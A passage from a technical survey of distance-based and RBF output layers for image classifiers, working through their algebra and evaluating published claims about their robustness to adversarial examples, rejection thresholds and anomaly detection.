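The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, as it did for two RBF units of equal width on the pixels. The remaining terms form a linear layer with weights 2μₖ and offset −‖μₖ‖². The boundary between two classes is a plane halfway between their centres, at right angles to the line that joins them. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) sets out this calculation for a classifier that learns new classes from a few examples. It uses Euclidean distance anyway, on the hypothesis that the feature extractor can learn all the nonlinearity the task needs.

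The conversion usually works in the other direction too. Start with any linear layer, with weights wₖ and offsets bₖ, and set μₖ = wₖ/2 + v, where v is one vector shared by all classes. Shifting every centre by v adds the same amount, 2v·f(x), to every logit, which softmax ignores. It also changes the lengths of the centres, so v can be chosen to make the offsets come out right:

(wₖ − w₁)·v = b₁ − bₖ + (‖w₁‖² − ‖wₖ‖²)/4

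For ten classes this gives nine linear equations, one for each class after the first, and v usually has hundreds of coordinates to solve for. A solution exists unless the weight differences happen to be linearly dependent. An ordinary ten-class softmax layer therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as some nearest-centre classifier, although the centres may be far from the features of any real image.

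According to *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018), the remaining difference between a linear layer and a distance layer is the offset. In a linear layer the offset is a trained constant, while in a distance layer it depends on the prototypes and, through the term −‖f(x)‖², on the input. That term matters only if a later step uses the absolute size of the distances.

### Two classes with numbers

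Suppose the features have two coordinates, with the centre of class A at (0, 0) and the centre of class B at (4, 0). An image with features (1, 0) has squared distances of 1 and 9 to the two centres. The equivalent linear layer has weights (0, 0) and (8, 0) and offsets 0 and −16, which gives logits of 0 and −8. The gap is 8 in both cases, so softmax gives class A a probability of 99.97% with either layer. Both layers also place the boundary where the first coordinate equals 2.

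The features (1, 30) are far from both centres, with squared distances of 901 and 909. The gap is still 8, so the probability is still 99.97%. Softmax has removed the property that made RBF units attractive, which is their low output far from the centres. The table shows the results for the same two points under other designs, where d is the distance to a centre.

| Output layer | Region of class B | Features (1, 0) | Features (1, 30) |
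|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over −d² | right of a line | A, 99.97% | A, 99.97% |
| Softmax over −d | right of the same line | A, 88% | A, 53% |
| Softmax over −d², with B twice as wide | outside a circle | A, 78% | B, almost 100% |
| Softmax over −d², with a second A centre at (8, 0) | a strip between two lines | A, 99.97% | A, 99.97% |
| Softmax over 10·exp(−d²) | right of the same line | A, 97.5% | tie, 50% |

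Giving each class its own width curves the boundary. If B is twice as wide as A, its squared distances count a quarter as much, and the region assigned to A shrinks to a disc of radius 2.67 centred at (−1.33, 0). Everything else belongs to B, including points on the far side of A. Almost everywhere far from the data, the classifier predicts the widest class with near-certainty, so separate widths do not make the classifier less confident there. Similarly, a separate covariance matrix for each class makes the boundary a curved quadratic surface, while a single Mahalanobis distance shared by all classes leaves it flat because the squared term cancels again.

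With several centres per class, the boundary is made of flat pieces and can take shapes that no linear layer on the same features can produce. In the example, class B becomes a strip with class A on both sides.

Confidence falls far from the centres only if the score levels off. The design in the last row does this by feeding the fading RBF responses into softmax as logits. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that RBF networks of this form, applied directly to the input, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data. Under a mild condition, ReLU networks instead give some distant input in almost every direction a confidence arbitrarily close to 1. A designer can also skip softmax and refuse any input that is too far from every centre.

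The boundary is the same line in three of the five rows. With any of those three scores, an attacker who only wants the wrong label has to move the features from (1, 0) past (2, 0).

### Local in feature space is not local in image space

The main objection to distance-based output layers is that a small change to the image can move the features a long way. The balls around the centres are in feature space, but the attacker changes pixels. If the feature extractor can stretch a small change by a factor of 50, an image change of ℓ2 length 0.02 may be enough to move the features by 1. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small input change into an arbitrarily large feature change, so a safe distance around a feature vector does not guarantee a safe distance around the image.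 They address this by limiting how much the network can stretch a change.

Ordinary networks provide good evidence for the objection, because many of them become nearest-centre classifiers without being designed to. If training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training images, the features of each class gather around their average, and the averages spread out at equal angles. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of this effect, describes the final layer as essentially choosing the nearest class mean. These networks are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, so that rule is not enough for robustness.

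Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested two large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after 400 epochs of training. Ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 made the networks misclassify every training image, although random noise of similar size barely disturbed the clusters. The feature vectors of the altered images pointed in almost the same direction as the average of a wrong class, rather than landing in the empty space between clusters. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping". With ten classes, the angle between any two class averages is about 96°, so the features had moved a long way.

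A local output unit does not stop an attack that lands near a wrong centre, because the attack switches on that centre's unit. The altered feature vectors varied in length, so a distance rule might detect some of them. Neural collapse describes training images and does not hold well on test images.

With adversarial training, the features of clean and altered images gathered around the same class averages, and the nearest-centre rule became robust even though only the feature extractor had changed. But robustness does not require tight clusters. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered images, produced robust networks whose features clustered much less tightly.

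Su and colleagues also built nearest-centre classifiers on the early layers of normally trained networks. These classified about 40% of the adversarial examples correctly, which suggests that much of the stretching happens in later layers. But the attack targeted the whole network, so the 40% measures resistance to transferred examples. Attacking the early-layer classifiers directly would presumably lower their accuracy.

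Khan and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of output layers. They trained a feature extractor with a softmax layer, froze it, and then fitted a linear SVM and one prototype per class on the same features. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 98.2% with softmax, 98.3% with the SVM and 97.8% with the prototypes. They attacked each layer with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the label. The average change was 0.91 for both linear layers and 1.57 for the prototypes. On CIFAR-10, the attack also needed larger changes against the prototypes than against the linear layers, but the average was only 0.194.

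The prototype layer's boundaries are also flat, so its advantage must come from where they lie or from how well the attack worked. Under 40 steps of PGD, all three classifiers fell to nearly zero accuracy on MNIST by ε = 0.20. Moving the boundary helped a little, but the shared feature extractor remained easy to attack.

### Convolutional prototype learning

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced the modern version of the LeNet-5 idea in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*. They attributed convolutional networks' errors on slightly altered images to the softmax layer. They replaced that layer with learned prototypes, one or more per class, and trained these together with the feature extractor.

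In distance-based cross-entropy, one of several losses they tried, the probability of prototype m is proportional to exp(−γ‖f(x) − m‖²), and the probability of a class is the sum over its prototypes. The score is the squared distance itself, which does not saturate, so the network needs none of the tricks LeNet-5 uses to keep the gradient from vanishing.

Yang and colleagues worked out that the boundary between two prototypes "is still linear", which they regarded as a weakness. To compensate, they added a prototype loss, λ‖f(x) − m‖², where m is the nearest prototype of the correct class. This loss pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster.

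Distance-based output layers were about as accurate as softmax, or slightly more so. A 32-layer residual network scored 92.50% on CIFAR-10 with softmax and 92.63% with prototypes and the extra loss. On handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes, softmax scored 97.55% and distance-based cross-entropy 97.58%. With one to five prototypes per class on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 90.4% and 90.7%, and was highest with one. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the feature extractor, which they say can turn even a complicated class into a single cluster, so extra prototypes would add little.

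The paper's introduction gives adversarial examples as a motivation, but its experiments include no attack. "Robust" in the title refers to accuracy with little training data and to rejection of unfamiliar images. With 3% of the MNIST training images, the prototype network scored 94.9% and the softmax network 50.8%. Using a distance threshold, the MNIST network rejected 99.99% of CIFAR-10 photographs and accepted 99.2% of digits. Tight clusters alone would be a weak defence, because the networks that Su and colleagues attacked already had very tight clusters.

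### A Euclidean layer on a normally trained ResNet

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) trained two ResNet-34 image networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, one with a linear last layer and one with a simple last layer based on Euclidean distance. Wang then attacked both with the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. Under a very small ℓ∞ perturbation, the linear network's accuracy collapsed, while the Euclidean network's stayed high.

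The algebra limits the possible causes of this result, which looks like strong support for distances. With one centre per class, ranking the classes by distance gives the same flat boundaries as ranking them by squared distance. The Euclidean layer must therefore have led training to different features, put the boundaries in better places, or made the gradient less useful to the attack. The last possibility is a particular concern because normally trained networks almost always fall to about 0% accuracy under PGD at ordinary budgets, and this comparison used only gradient attacks.

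Wang's own explanation is that a linear logit is more sensitive to changes in the features. Let z be the feature vector, w the weights or the centre, and e the change. The relative change in a linear logit is

‖e‖·|cos γ| / (‖z‖·|cos θ|)

where θ is the angle between z and w, and γ is the angle between e and w. For a distance, the relative change is at most ‖e‖/‖z − w‖. Vectors in spaces with many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular, so cos θ is close to zero and the linear logit changes by a large fraction. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Wang measured average angles of 67° between features and the weights of the correct class, and 90° for the other classes.

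However, the relative change in a single logit is a poor guide to the classifier's decision. In the earlier example, moving the features from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0) changes the linear logit of class B from −8 to −4 (50%) and the distance to B's centre from 3 to 2.5 (17%). The distance is much less sensitive by this measure, but the features are now halfway to the boundary in both classifiers, which will switch to class B at the same point. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual logits and leaves open the effect on the overall prediction.

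The second half of the argument is that insensitivity also makes it harder to tell similar classes apart, and the experiments support this half better than the first. Wang replaced the linear layer of an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model with a plain Euclidean one and gained 4.6 points under one gradient attack. The same replacement in one of the most robust ImageNet models lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 points and clean accuracy by 2 points.

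### Hybrid prototypes and an attack designed for them

To keep the advantages of both layers, Wang built a method called Hybrid Prototype Mixing. It classifies a batch of images as follows:

1. The network's linear layer gives each image a provisional label.
2. The method averages the features of the images with the same provisional label, which gives one temporary prototype per class.
3. A learned linear map combines each temporary prototype with a stable one, a running average of the class's features from training.
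4. The final logit of each class is minus the distance to its combined prototype.

Since the temporary prototypes come from the batch, the answer for one image can depend on which other images are processed with it.

Wang warns that this design causes gradient masking. A provisional label is a discrete choice, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. During training, the method uses the hard label to compute the output and the softmax probabilities to compute the gradient (the straight-through estimator). This gradient is a poor approximation for an attacker to follow. When a small step flips a provisional label, the prototypes also change abruptly, so the gradient from the previous step may no longer point the right way. Wang found that an early version, which used only the temporary prototypes, seemed robust only because of masking, and that an attack on the linear layer broke it.

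To get around this, Wang proposed the Mixed Surrogate Attack, which attacks two substitutes and tests the resulting adversarial examples on the real model. One substitute is the linear layer alone, because fooling it corrupts the provisional labels. The other replaces the hard labels with probabilities throughout, which makes the whole model smooth. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, then attacks the real model directly. The reported robust accuracy is the lowest that any of these attacks produced.

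Wang froze the feature extractors of several adversarially trained models and adversarially trained the new output layer on top of them. On four CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The strongest model's robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%. Robust accuracy also rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points on three CIFAR-100 models, and by 1.5 to 2.7 points on four ImageNet models at 4/255.

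The CIFAR tests used a quarter of the test images, so a gain of 1.6 points is about 40 images and a gain of 0.4 points is about 10. The attacks took 40 steps instead of the usual 100 and left out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Wang estimates that these shortcuts raise all the accuracies by about half a point. The original models faced the same shortened attack, but a weaker attack may overstate the robustness of an unusual defence more than that of an ordinary one. Khan and colleagues note that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences, 13 lost more than 10 points. Gains of about 2 points could easily disappear under an attack that followed both substitutes at once, or one designed for the way the batch affects the prototypes.

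The most informative results come from removing parts of the method. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet model that lost 3.2 points with a plain Euclidean layer.

| Output layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear layer | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Plain Euclidean layer | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Hybrid, without the stable prototypes | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Hybrid, without the learned mixing | 78.2% | 58.8% |
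| Full hybrid method | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Full hybrid method, with inner products instead of distances | 73.1% | 55.3% |

Using distance alone made this model worse, and it improved only when Wang combined all the parts. In the last row, distances score 5.3 points higher than inner products. For the same combined prototypes, however, the two rules differ only by an offset for each class, so the gap probably comes more from the missing offsets or the fine-tuning than from any special property of distance.

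### Prototypes inside adversarial training

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, made no attempt to get robustness from the output layer alone. Their method, Adv-DPNP, uses one vector cₖ per class as both the prototype and the weights of the linear layer. It keeps every cₖ at the same length α (40 in the experiments). Since

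‖f(x) − cₖ‖² = ‖f(x)‖² + α² − 2cₖ·f(x)

the class with the largest inner product is always the class with the nearest prototype. The linear and distance-based rules are identical here by design.

The loss has four terms. Cross-entropy rewards the correct class, the second term pulls features towards the correct prototype, and the third pushes each prototype away from the nearest other prototype. The fourth, similar to the penalty in TRADES, keeps the predictions for a clean image and its altered version close. Altered images train the feature extractor but not the prototypes, which Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues update only on clean images to keep the attack from shifting them.

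A ResNet-18 was trained with each method, using ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table compares clean accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies, and AT-HE rescales features and weights to a fixed length.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
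|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.39% | 0.00% | 76.24% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

Adv-DPNP had the best clean accuracy among the defended networks, by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 points on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, its lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 0.18 points, or 18 images out of 10,000, which could come from chance differences between training runs. On CIFAR-100 it was behind both AT-HE and MART under the same attack. The benefit is therefore mainly better clean accuracy at about the same robustness.

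These figures are more reliable than most in this field. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 500 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 53.3% to only 52.5%, and using twenty random starts instead of one changed it by about half a point. An attack on the method's full loss did about as well as one on cross-entropy. PGD also reached 100% success once the perturbation budget was large enough, as expected when gradients are useful.

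On CIFAR-10, the prototypes in Adv-DPNP changed the feature space substantially but raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point over plain adversarial training. The average angle between a class's weights and those of the nearest other class rose from 73.9° to 95.3°, close to the 96.4° that ten equally spaced classes can reach. The distance from a prototype to the nearest other prototype, divided by the average distance from the class's features to the prototype, rose from 0.60 to 1.68.

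## Output layers that refuse inputs far from every centre

Softmax discards the absolute size of the distances, so a nearest-centre classifier that ends in softmax can assign 99.97% probability to one class for an image whose features lie far from every centre. A designer can use the absolute distances by adding a rejection threshold, a distance from the nearest centre beyond which the classifier outputs no class. An attack that pushes an image away from the data should then lead to a rejection instead of a wrong answer.

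### Two reasons to refuse an input

In the earlier example, the centre for class A is (0, 0) and the centre for class B is (4, 0). The features (2, 0) lie halfway between them, so softmax gives each class 50%. A classifier that refuses this input rejects it for ambiguity. The features (1, 30) are nearer to A than to B, so they are not ambiguous, but no training image lies near them, and refusing them is rejection for lack of data.

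A rule that requires a softmax confidence of at least 90% refuses (2, 0) and accepts (1, 30). A rule that requires a squared distance of at most 3 refuses both, but with a limit of 5 it accepts (2, 0), even though that point is equally close to two centres. A distance threshold therefore refuses every ambiguous input only if the accepted regions around the centres do not overlap.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues found the same difference on a toy problem with three classes of points in a plane. With a 90% confidence threshold, an ordinary network refused only points near the boundaries between classes and gave confident predictions across large empty areas. The same network with a distance-based output layer also refused points in most of the empty areas.

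### The deep-RBF network of 2018

Their design, the deep-RBF network, keeps an ordinary feature extractor f and gives each class k the score

dₖ(x) = ‖Aₖᵀf(x) + bₖ‖ₚᵖ

The matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ are learned, and ‖·‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, each raised to the power p. The predicted class is the one with the smallest score. With p = 2 and bₖ = −Aₖᵀμₖ, the score is a squared distance to the centre μₖ, in which AₖAₖᵀ replaces the Σ⁻¹ of the Mahalanobis distance.

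The number of columns in Aₖ affects which inputs the layer rejects. The most accurate versions had ten features and two columns, so each score depended on only two weighted sums of the features. The features can then move in eight independent directions without changing dₖ. The accepted region for a class extends infinitely in those directions, although Habib Zadeh and colleagues describe the regions as finite and narrow. A matrix with ten independent columns would give a bounded region.

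For a training image with correct class y, the metric-learning loss is

d_y(x) + Σⱼ max(0, λ − dⱼ(x))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The first term pulls the features towards the centre of the correct class. The second pushes each wrong class away until its distance reaches the margin λ, then stops. This push also prevents the collapse that the extra term in LeNet-5's loss guarded against.

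The loss avoids vanishing gradients because it acts on the distance rather than on exp(−d). With p = 1, its slope with respect to each weighted sum is +1 or −1, so an image far from the correct centre gets as strong a gradient as one close to it. The extractor also uses ReLUs instead of the S-shaped functions that made LeNet-5 hard to train.

LeNet-5's loss for training its centres was

d_y(x) + log(exp(−λ) + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ(x)))

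with the sum over all classes. The logarithm is close to minus the smallest of λ and the distances. Suppose λ = 100, the correct class is at distance 40, and two wrong classes are at 60 and 70. The LeNet-5 loss is then almost exactly 40 − 40 = 0, so training leaves the image where it is. The metric-learning loss is 40 + 40 + 30 = 110, so training keeps pulling the image in and pushing both wrong classes away. This matters for a threshold, which can only be tight if images of the correct class end up close to their centre.

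At test time, the network rejects an input if its distance to the nearest centre exceeds a threshold T. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also give a smooth version of the loss, whose outputs can be read as probabilities, with an extra output for "none of these classes". That output is the largest when the nearest distance exceeds about λ/2, where λ is the margin. Their usual margin of 550 gives a threshold of about 275. This threshold lowered accuracy on MNIST to about 98%.

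### Accuracy and simple attacks on MNIST

Without rejection, the deep-RBF network scored 99.22% on MNIST, and the same two-layer convolutional extractor with softmax scored 99.06%, a difference of 16 images out of 10,000. The gain depended on how the distance was defined. With p = 1 and the identity matrix for Aₖ, the deep-RBF network scored 98.39%, below softmax.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues attacked the first 100 test images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. They ran FGSM, an iterated version, and an attack that follows the gradient instead of its sign, all with the default settings of the Foolbox attack library. They chose thresholds that brought clean accuracy down to 98% or 95%, and trained some networks on images with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.2). The table gives the average number of targets, out of nine, that each attack reached per image. The networks in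 the deep-RBF rows were trained with the metric-learning loss.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.06% | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Softmax, noise in training | 99.12% | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Deep-RBF | 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| Deep-RBF, noise in training | 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Deep-RBF | 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| Deep-RBF, noise in training | 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

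The best result, 0.03, means that the iterated attack succeeded in 3 of 900 attempts. A stricter threshold and noise in training both helped, though noise did not help the softmax network. But the iterated attack also failed in about 800 of 900 attempts against the undefended softmax network, which has adversarial examples for practically every image, so it is too weak to show that a defence works. It even reached more targets on the deep-RBF network trained without noise, at 98% accuracy, than on the softmax network, although it needed larger changes.

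Untargeted attacks only lower the score of the correct class. Most of the images altered this way fell in the reject region, so Habib Zadeh and colleagues counted these attacks as failures. A threshold should achieve this against an attacker who does not know about it.

### The stronger attack

Habib Zadeh and colleagues also ran a targeted attack with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function as well as its slope. They report that it could often find an adversarial example. The percentages in their transfer tests are consistent with about 900 adversarial examples for the deep-RBF networks trained without noise, which would mean that the attack reached nearly every target.

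At the 98% threshold, attacks on the deep-RBF layer needed changes about 50% larger than attacks on softmax. Their average ℓ2 size was about 2.0 without noise in training and 3.2 with it, compared with 1.4 and 2.1 for softmax.

Tightening the threshold to 95% did not further increase the size of the changes the attack found. Without noise, the average change fell from 2.0 to about 1.8. The smallest successful change cannot shrink when the threshold tightens, because any image that passes the strict threshold also passes the loose one. The attack must therefore have missed smaller changes at the loose threshold, where the true average minimum is below 2.0.

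Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that many of these images are not really adversarial, because the attack made them resemble the target digit and some "may even fool humans". Their printed examples, from networks trained with noise, do show larger and more digit-like changes for the deep-RBF network than for softmax. They did not ask people to label the images, though, so nobody knows how many had changed class. They note that they tested one dataset with a small extractor, and name CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the next step.

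### Prototypes on the coordinate axes

In 2019, *Radial Prediction Layers* proposed a simpler layer that puts one fixed prototype on each coordinate axis, all at the same distance from the origin. The probability of a class is 1 at its prototype and falls exponentially with distance from it. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so an unfamiliar input can get a low probability for every class.

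The loss is the distance to the correct prototype. It needs no term to push classes apart, because fixed prototypes cannot collapse onto one point. On MNIST the layer scored 98.80%, against 98.78% for softmax, and it could be trained on ImageNet with a standard deep network. The network gave low confidence to images from ImageNet classes it had never seen.

The only robustness test used FGSM on MNIST, where accuracy fell much more slowly than with softmax. FGSM uses the gradient of the training loss, which includes only the correct prototype, so this test has the same weakness as the 2014 test of the shallow RBF network.

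### What an attacker does about a threshold

An adaptive attacker against a deep-RBF network changes the input x until its distance d_t(x) to a wrong class t is the smallest of the class distances and is also below the rejection threshold T.

The threshold does force the attacker to change the features more. In the two-centre example, an image with features (1, 0) has to move a distance of 1 in feature space to cross the boundary at 2. If the classifier accepts only features within distance 1 of a centre, the image has to reach 3, a move of 2. Even an extremely strict threshold could only raise the required move to 3, the distance to the centre of B. With an extractor that stretches changes by a factor of 50, as before, such a threshold would raise the required image change from 0.02 to 0.06.

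Face recognition systems work in just this way. They accept someone's identity if the feature vector of a photograph is close enough to a stored template. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked such a system by following the gradient of

½‖t − f(x)‖²

where t is the template of the person to impersonate. Each step moved the most affected pixel value by one grey level out of 255, and the attack stopped when the distance fell below the threshold. The threshold was strict enough that an ordinary impostor would succeed once in 1,000 tries.

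The distance rule was easier to fool than the softmax layer it replaced. The attack started from photographs of twelve people and was used to impersonate each of 2,622 identities. Against the distance rule, it succeeded every time with both Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. Against the original softmax network, it succeeded about 98% of the time and needed changes that were slightly more visible.

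### Copying another image's features

An attacker can also ignore centres and thresholds altogether and copy the features of a real image. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from a source image and a guide image of another class, and searched for an image x′ that minimises

‖f(x′) − f(guide)‖²

while changing no pixel value of the source by more than 10 out of 255 (an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.04). People could barely see the changes, and no trace of the guide was visible in them.

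On 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, the network gave the altered image the guide's class 95% of the time and never gave it the source's class. Several other networks gave it the guide's class 97% to 100% of the time. The features of the altered images were also typical of real images. For a GoogLeNet, the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images in 87% of cases. The features were not unusual in outlier tests that compared them with those of real images near the guide.

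Any rule that looks only at f(x) must treat two images with the same features alike, and this includes distance thresholds, density estimates and Mahalanobis detectors. A perfect copy is not even necessary. By the triangle inequality,

‖f(x′) − μ‖ ≤ ‖f(guide) − μ‖ + ‖f(x′) − f(guide)‖

so if the guide lies at distance 2 from its centre and the threshold is 5, the classifier accepts any copy whose features are within 3 of the guide's. An attacker can choose a very typical guide to leave plenty of room for error.

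A defender can try to make feature copying harder by checking several layers. Sabour and colleagues needed larger pixel changes to copy features from layers close to the input. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) compares an input with its nearest training images at every layer and reports low confidence when their labels disagree. A feature-copying attack aimed at the first layer still succeeded against this defence on 19.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at ε = 0.1. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) discusses this kind of attack as a way to make safety filters flag harmless pictures.

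### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, added rejection to networks that were already trained. Their OpenMax layer averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class, then fits a distribution to the distances between those vectors and their class average. If a new image's logit vector is unusually far from a class's average, OpenMax lowers that class's logit and moves the difference to an extra class called "unknown". Bendale and Boult reported that OpenMax corrected or rejected many adversarial images, but those images were made by attacking the original softmax network.

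Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked OpenMax on a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. They started from twelve images, including four that show nothing recognisable, and tried to get each one classified as every other class. In one version, they aimed for a logit vector with 100 for the target class and −100 for all others. In the other, they aimed for the target class's average logit vector, which OpenMax also uses.

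| Output layer | Target: 100 and −100 | Target: class average |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.0–100% | 95.0–100% |
| OpenMax | 64.5–91.0% | 94.7–100% |

The ranges show the success rates across the twelve images. OpenMax did well against the first version because no real image has logits of 100 and −100, so these targets lie far from every class average. It gave no protection when the attack aimed at a class average, where Rozsa and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between OpenMax and softmax.

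The fooled network often had low confidence in its new label. In one example, it classified a picture as a stingray with 92.2% confidence before the attack and as a goldfish with 28.9% confidence afterwards. A confidence threshold might have caught that image, but the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, so the 28.9% figure does not show how confident a longer attack could make the network. The attack exploits the network's features, and *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that OpenMax does nothing to improve them.

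### FADER and flat reject regions

*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2022) uses RBF networks to detect adversarial examples. Earlier detectors attached a Gaussian-kernel SVM to one or more layers of a trained network and rejected any input that scored low for every class. These SVMs needed hundreds or thousands of stored examples. FADER replaces them with small RBF networks whose centres and widths are learned. On MNIST, 10 centres replaced 736 stored examples, and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

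They also designed an attack for detectors with a reject class. It minimises

s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′)

where s_y is the score of the correct class and the maximum runs over the wrong classes, leaving out the reject class. An attack that includes the reject class may simply get the image rejected.

Even with this objective, ordinary PGD got stuck inside the reject regions, where the Gaussian units are nearly flat. The new attack, PGD-LS, tries step sizes that double each time and keeps the best one, so it can jump across flat areas. The table gives accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size up to 1.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Crecchi and colleagues set every detector to refuse 10% of clean images and counted any refusal of an attacked image as correct.

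| Detector | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD-LS | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| SVM on one layer | 82% | 60% | 43% | 46% |
| RBF network on one layer | 84% | 59% | 40% | 46% |
| SVMs on three layers | 100% | 71% | 95% | 53% |
| RBF networks on three layers | 74% | 62% | 40% | 45% |

The three-layer SVM detector looked almost perfect under ordinary PGD, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 53%. This is gradient masking by local units, the same problem Han and Rubinstein found in SVMs on raw pixels. PGD-LS was not always the stronger attack, so the lower accuracy for each dataset is the better estimate.

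On MNIST the detectors kept about 40 points more accuracy than the undefended network, a real gain at this budget. On CIFAR-10 the RBF detectors kept 40% and the undefended network 38%. Under this scoring, refusing one image in ten at random would raise the undefended network's 38% to about 44%, which is better than the RBF detectors did. The budget was also tiny, since a change of ℓ2 size 0.2 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image is less than one grey level per number.

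### A small car that stops when it is unsure

In *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey put a deep-RBF network in a one-tenth-scale car that steers using camera images. Because rejection requires classes, they divided the steering angle into ten ranges of 6° each. The car stopped when the reject output rose above 0.6. The attack was a black line laid across the track, which can make a steering network turn sharply.

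In twelve runs, the car with the deep-RBF network left the track twice, drove past the line three times and stopped safely seven times. With an ordinary network, it left the track eight times and stayed on it four times. (The published table has the two columns the wrong way round, judging by the text.)

On recorded images, the detector caught 109 of the 120 with lines and raised about 4 false alarms on the 908 clean ones. Burruss and colleagues chose the 0.6 threshold by looking at these same images, so the detector would probably do worse on new ones. Without the threshold, the network refused a quarter of the clean images.

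The same paper tests a different kind of attack, in which the attacker adds mislabelled pictures to the training data. The attacker puts a yellow sticker on pictures of traffic signs and labels them as 80 km/h, so that the trained network will read any sign with a sticker as an 80 km/h sign. When poisoned pictures made up 35% of the 80 km/h class's training data, the attack worked about 90% of the time on an ordinary network and almost never on the deep-RBF network. At 70%, it worked on both.

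These results are useful for a safety monitor, but they provide little evidence about robustness to adversarial examples. Nobody optimised the black line against the deep-RBF network, and the line was a large, visible object absent from the training pictures, which is the kind of input that rejection for lack of data should catch.

### Far from the data and close to the data

For inputs far from the data, local scores have a proven advantage over ordinary ReLU networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* states how far is far enough for an RBF network with K classes that works directly on the input and ends in softmax. Every class gets a probability within δ of 1/K if the distance r from the input to the nearest training example satisfies

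r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(S / log(1 + Kδ))

Here γ sets the width of the units, and S is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, S = 10, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the distance must be at least 9.6. An image that differs from every training image by 1 at 94 pixels is far enough, so the network gives each class a probability between 9% and 11%.

The proof for ReLU networks follows an input outward along a straight line from the origin. The line crosses a finite number of the network's linear regions and then stays in the last one. In that region every logit changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the logit with the highest rate grows without limit and the softmax probability of its class approaches 1. A confidence threshold cannot reject such inputs, because confidence is highest furthest from the data.

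The same argument works in favour of a distance-based output layer on a ReLU extractor. Far along the line, the features also move in a straight line at constant speed, so their distance to every centre eventually exceeds any threshold, unless the features stop moving or move in a direction that the distance ignores.

Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so real images cannot be infinitely far away, and neither result shows how a network responds to a strange photograph. Local units are not the only remedy. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) gives a method for ReLU networks that guarantees low confidence far from the training data. The method also certifies low confidence in a small region around particular unfamiliar inputs.

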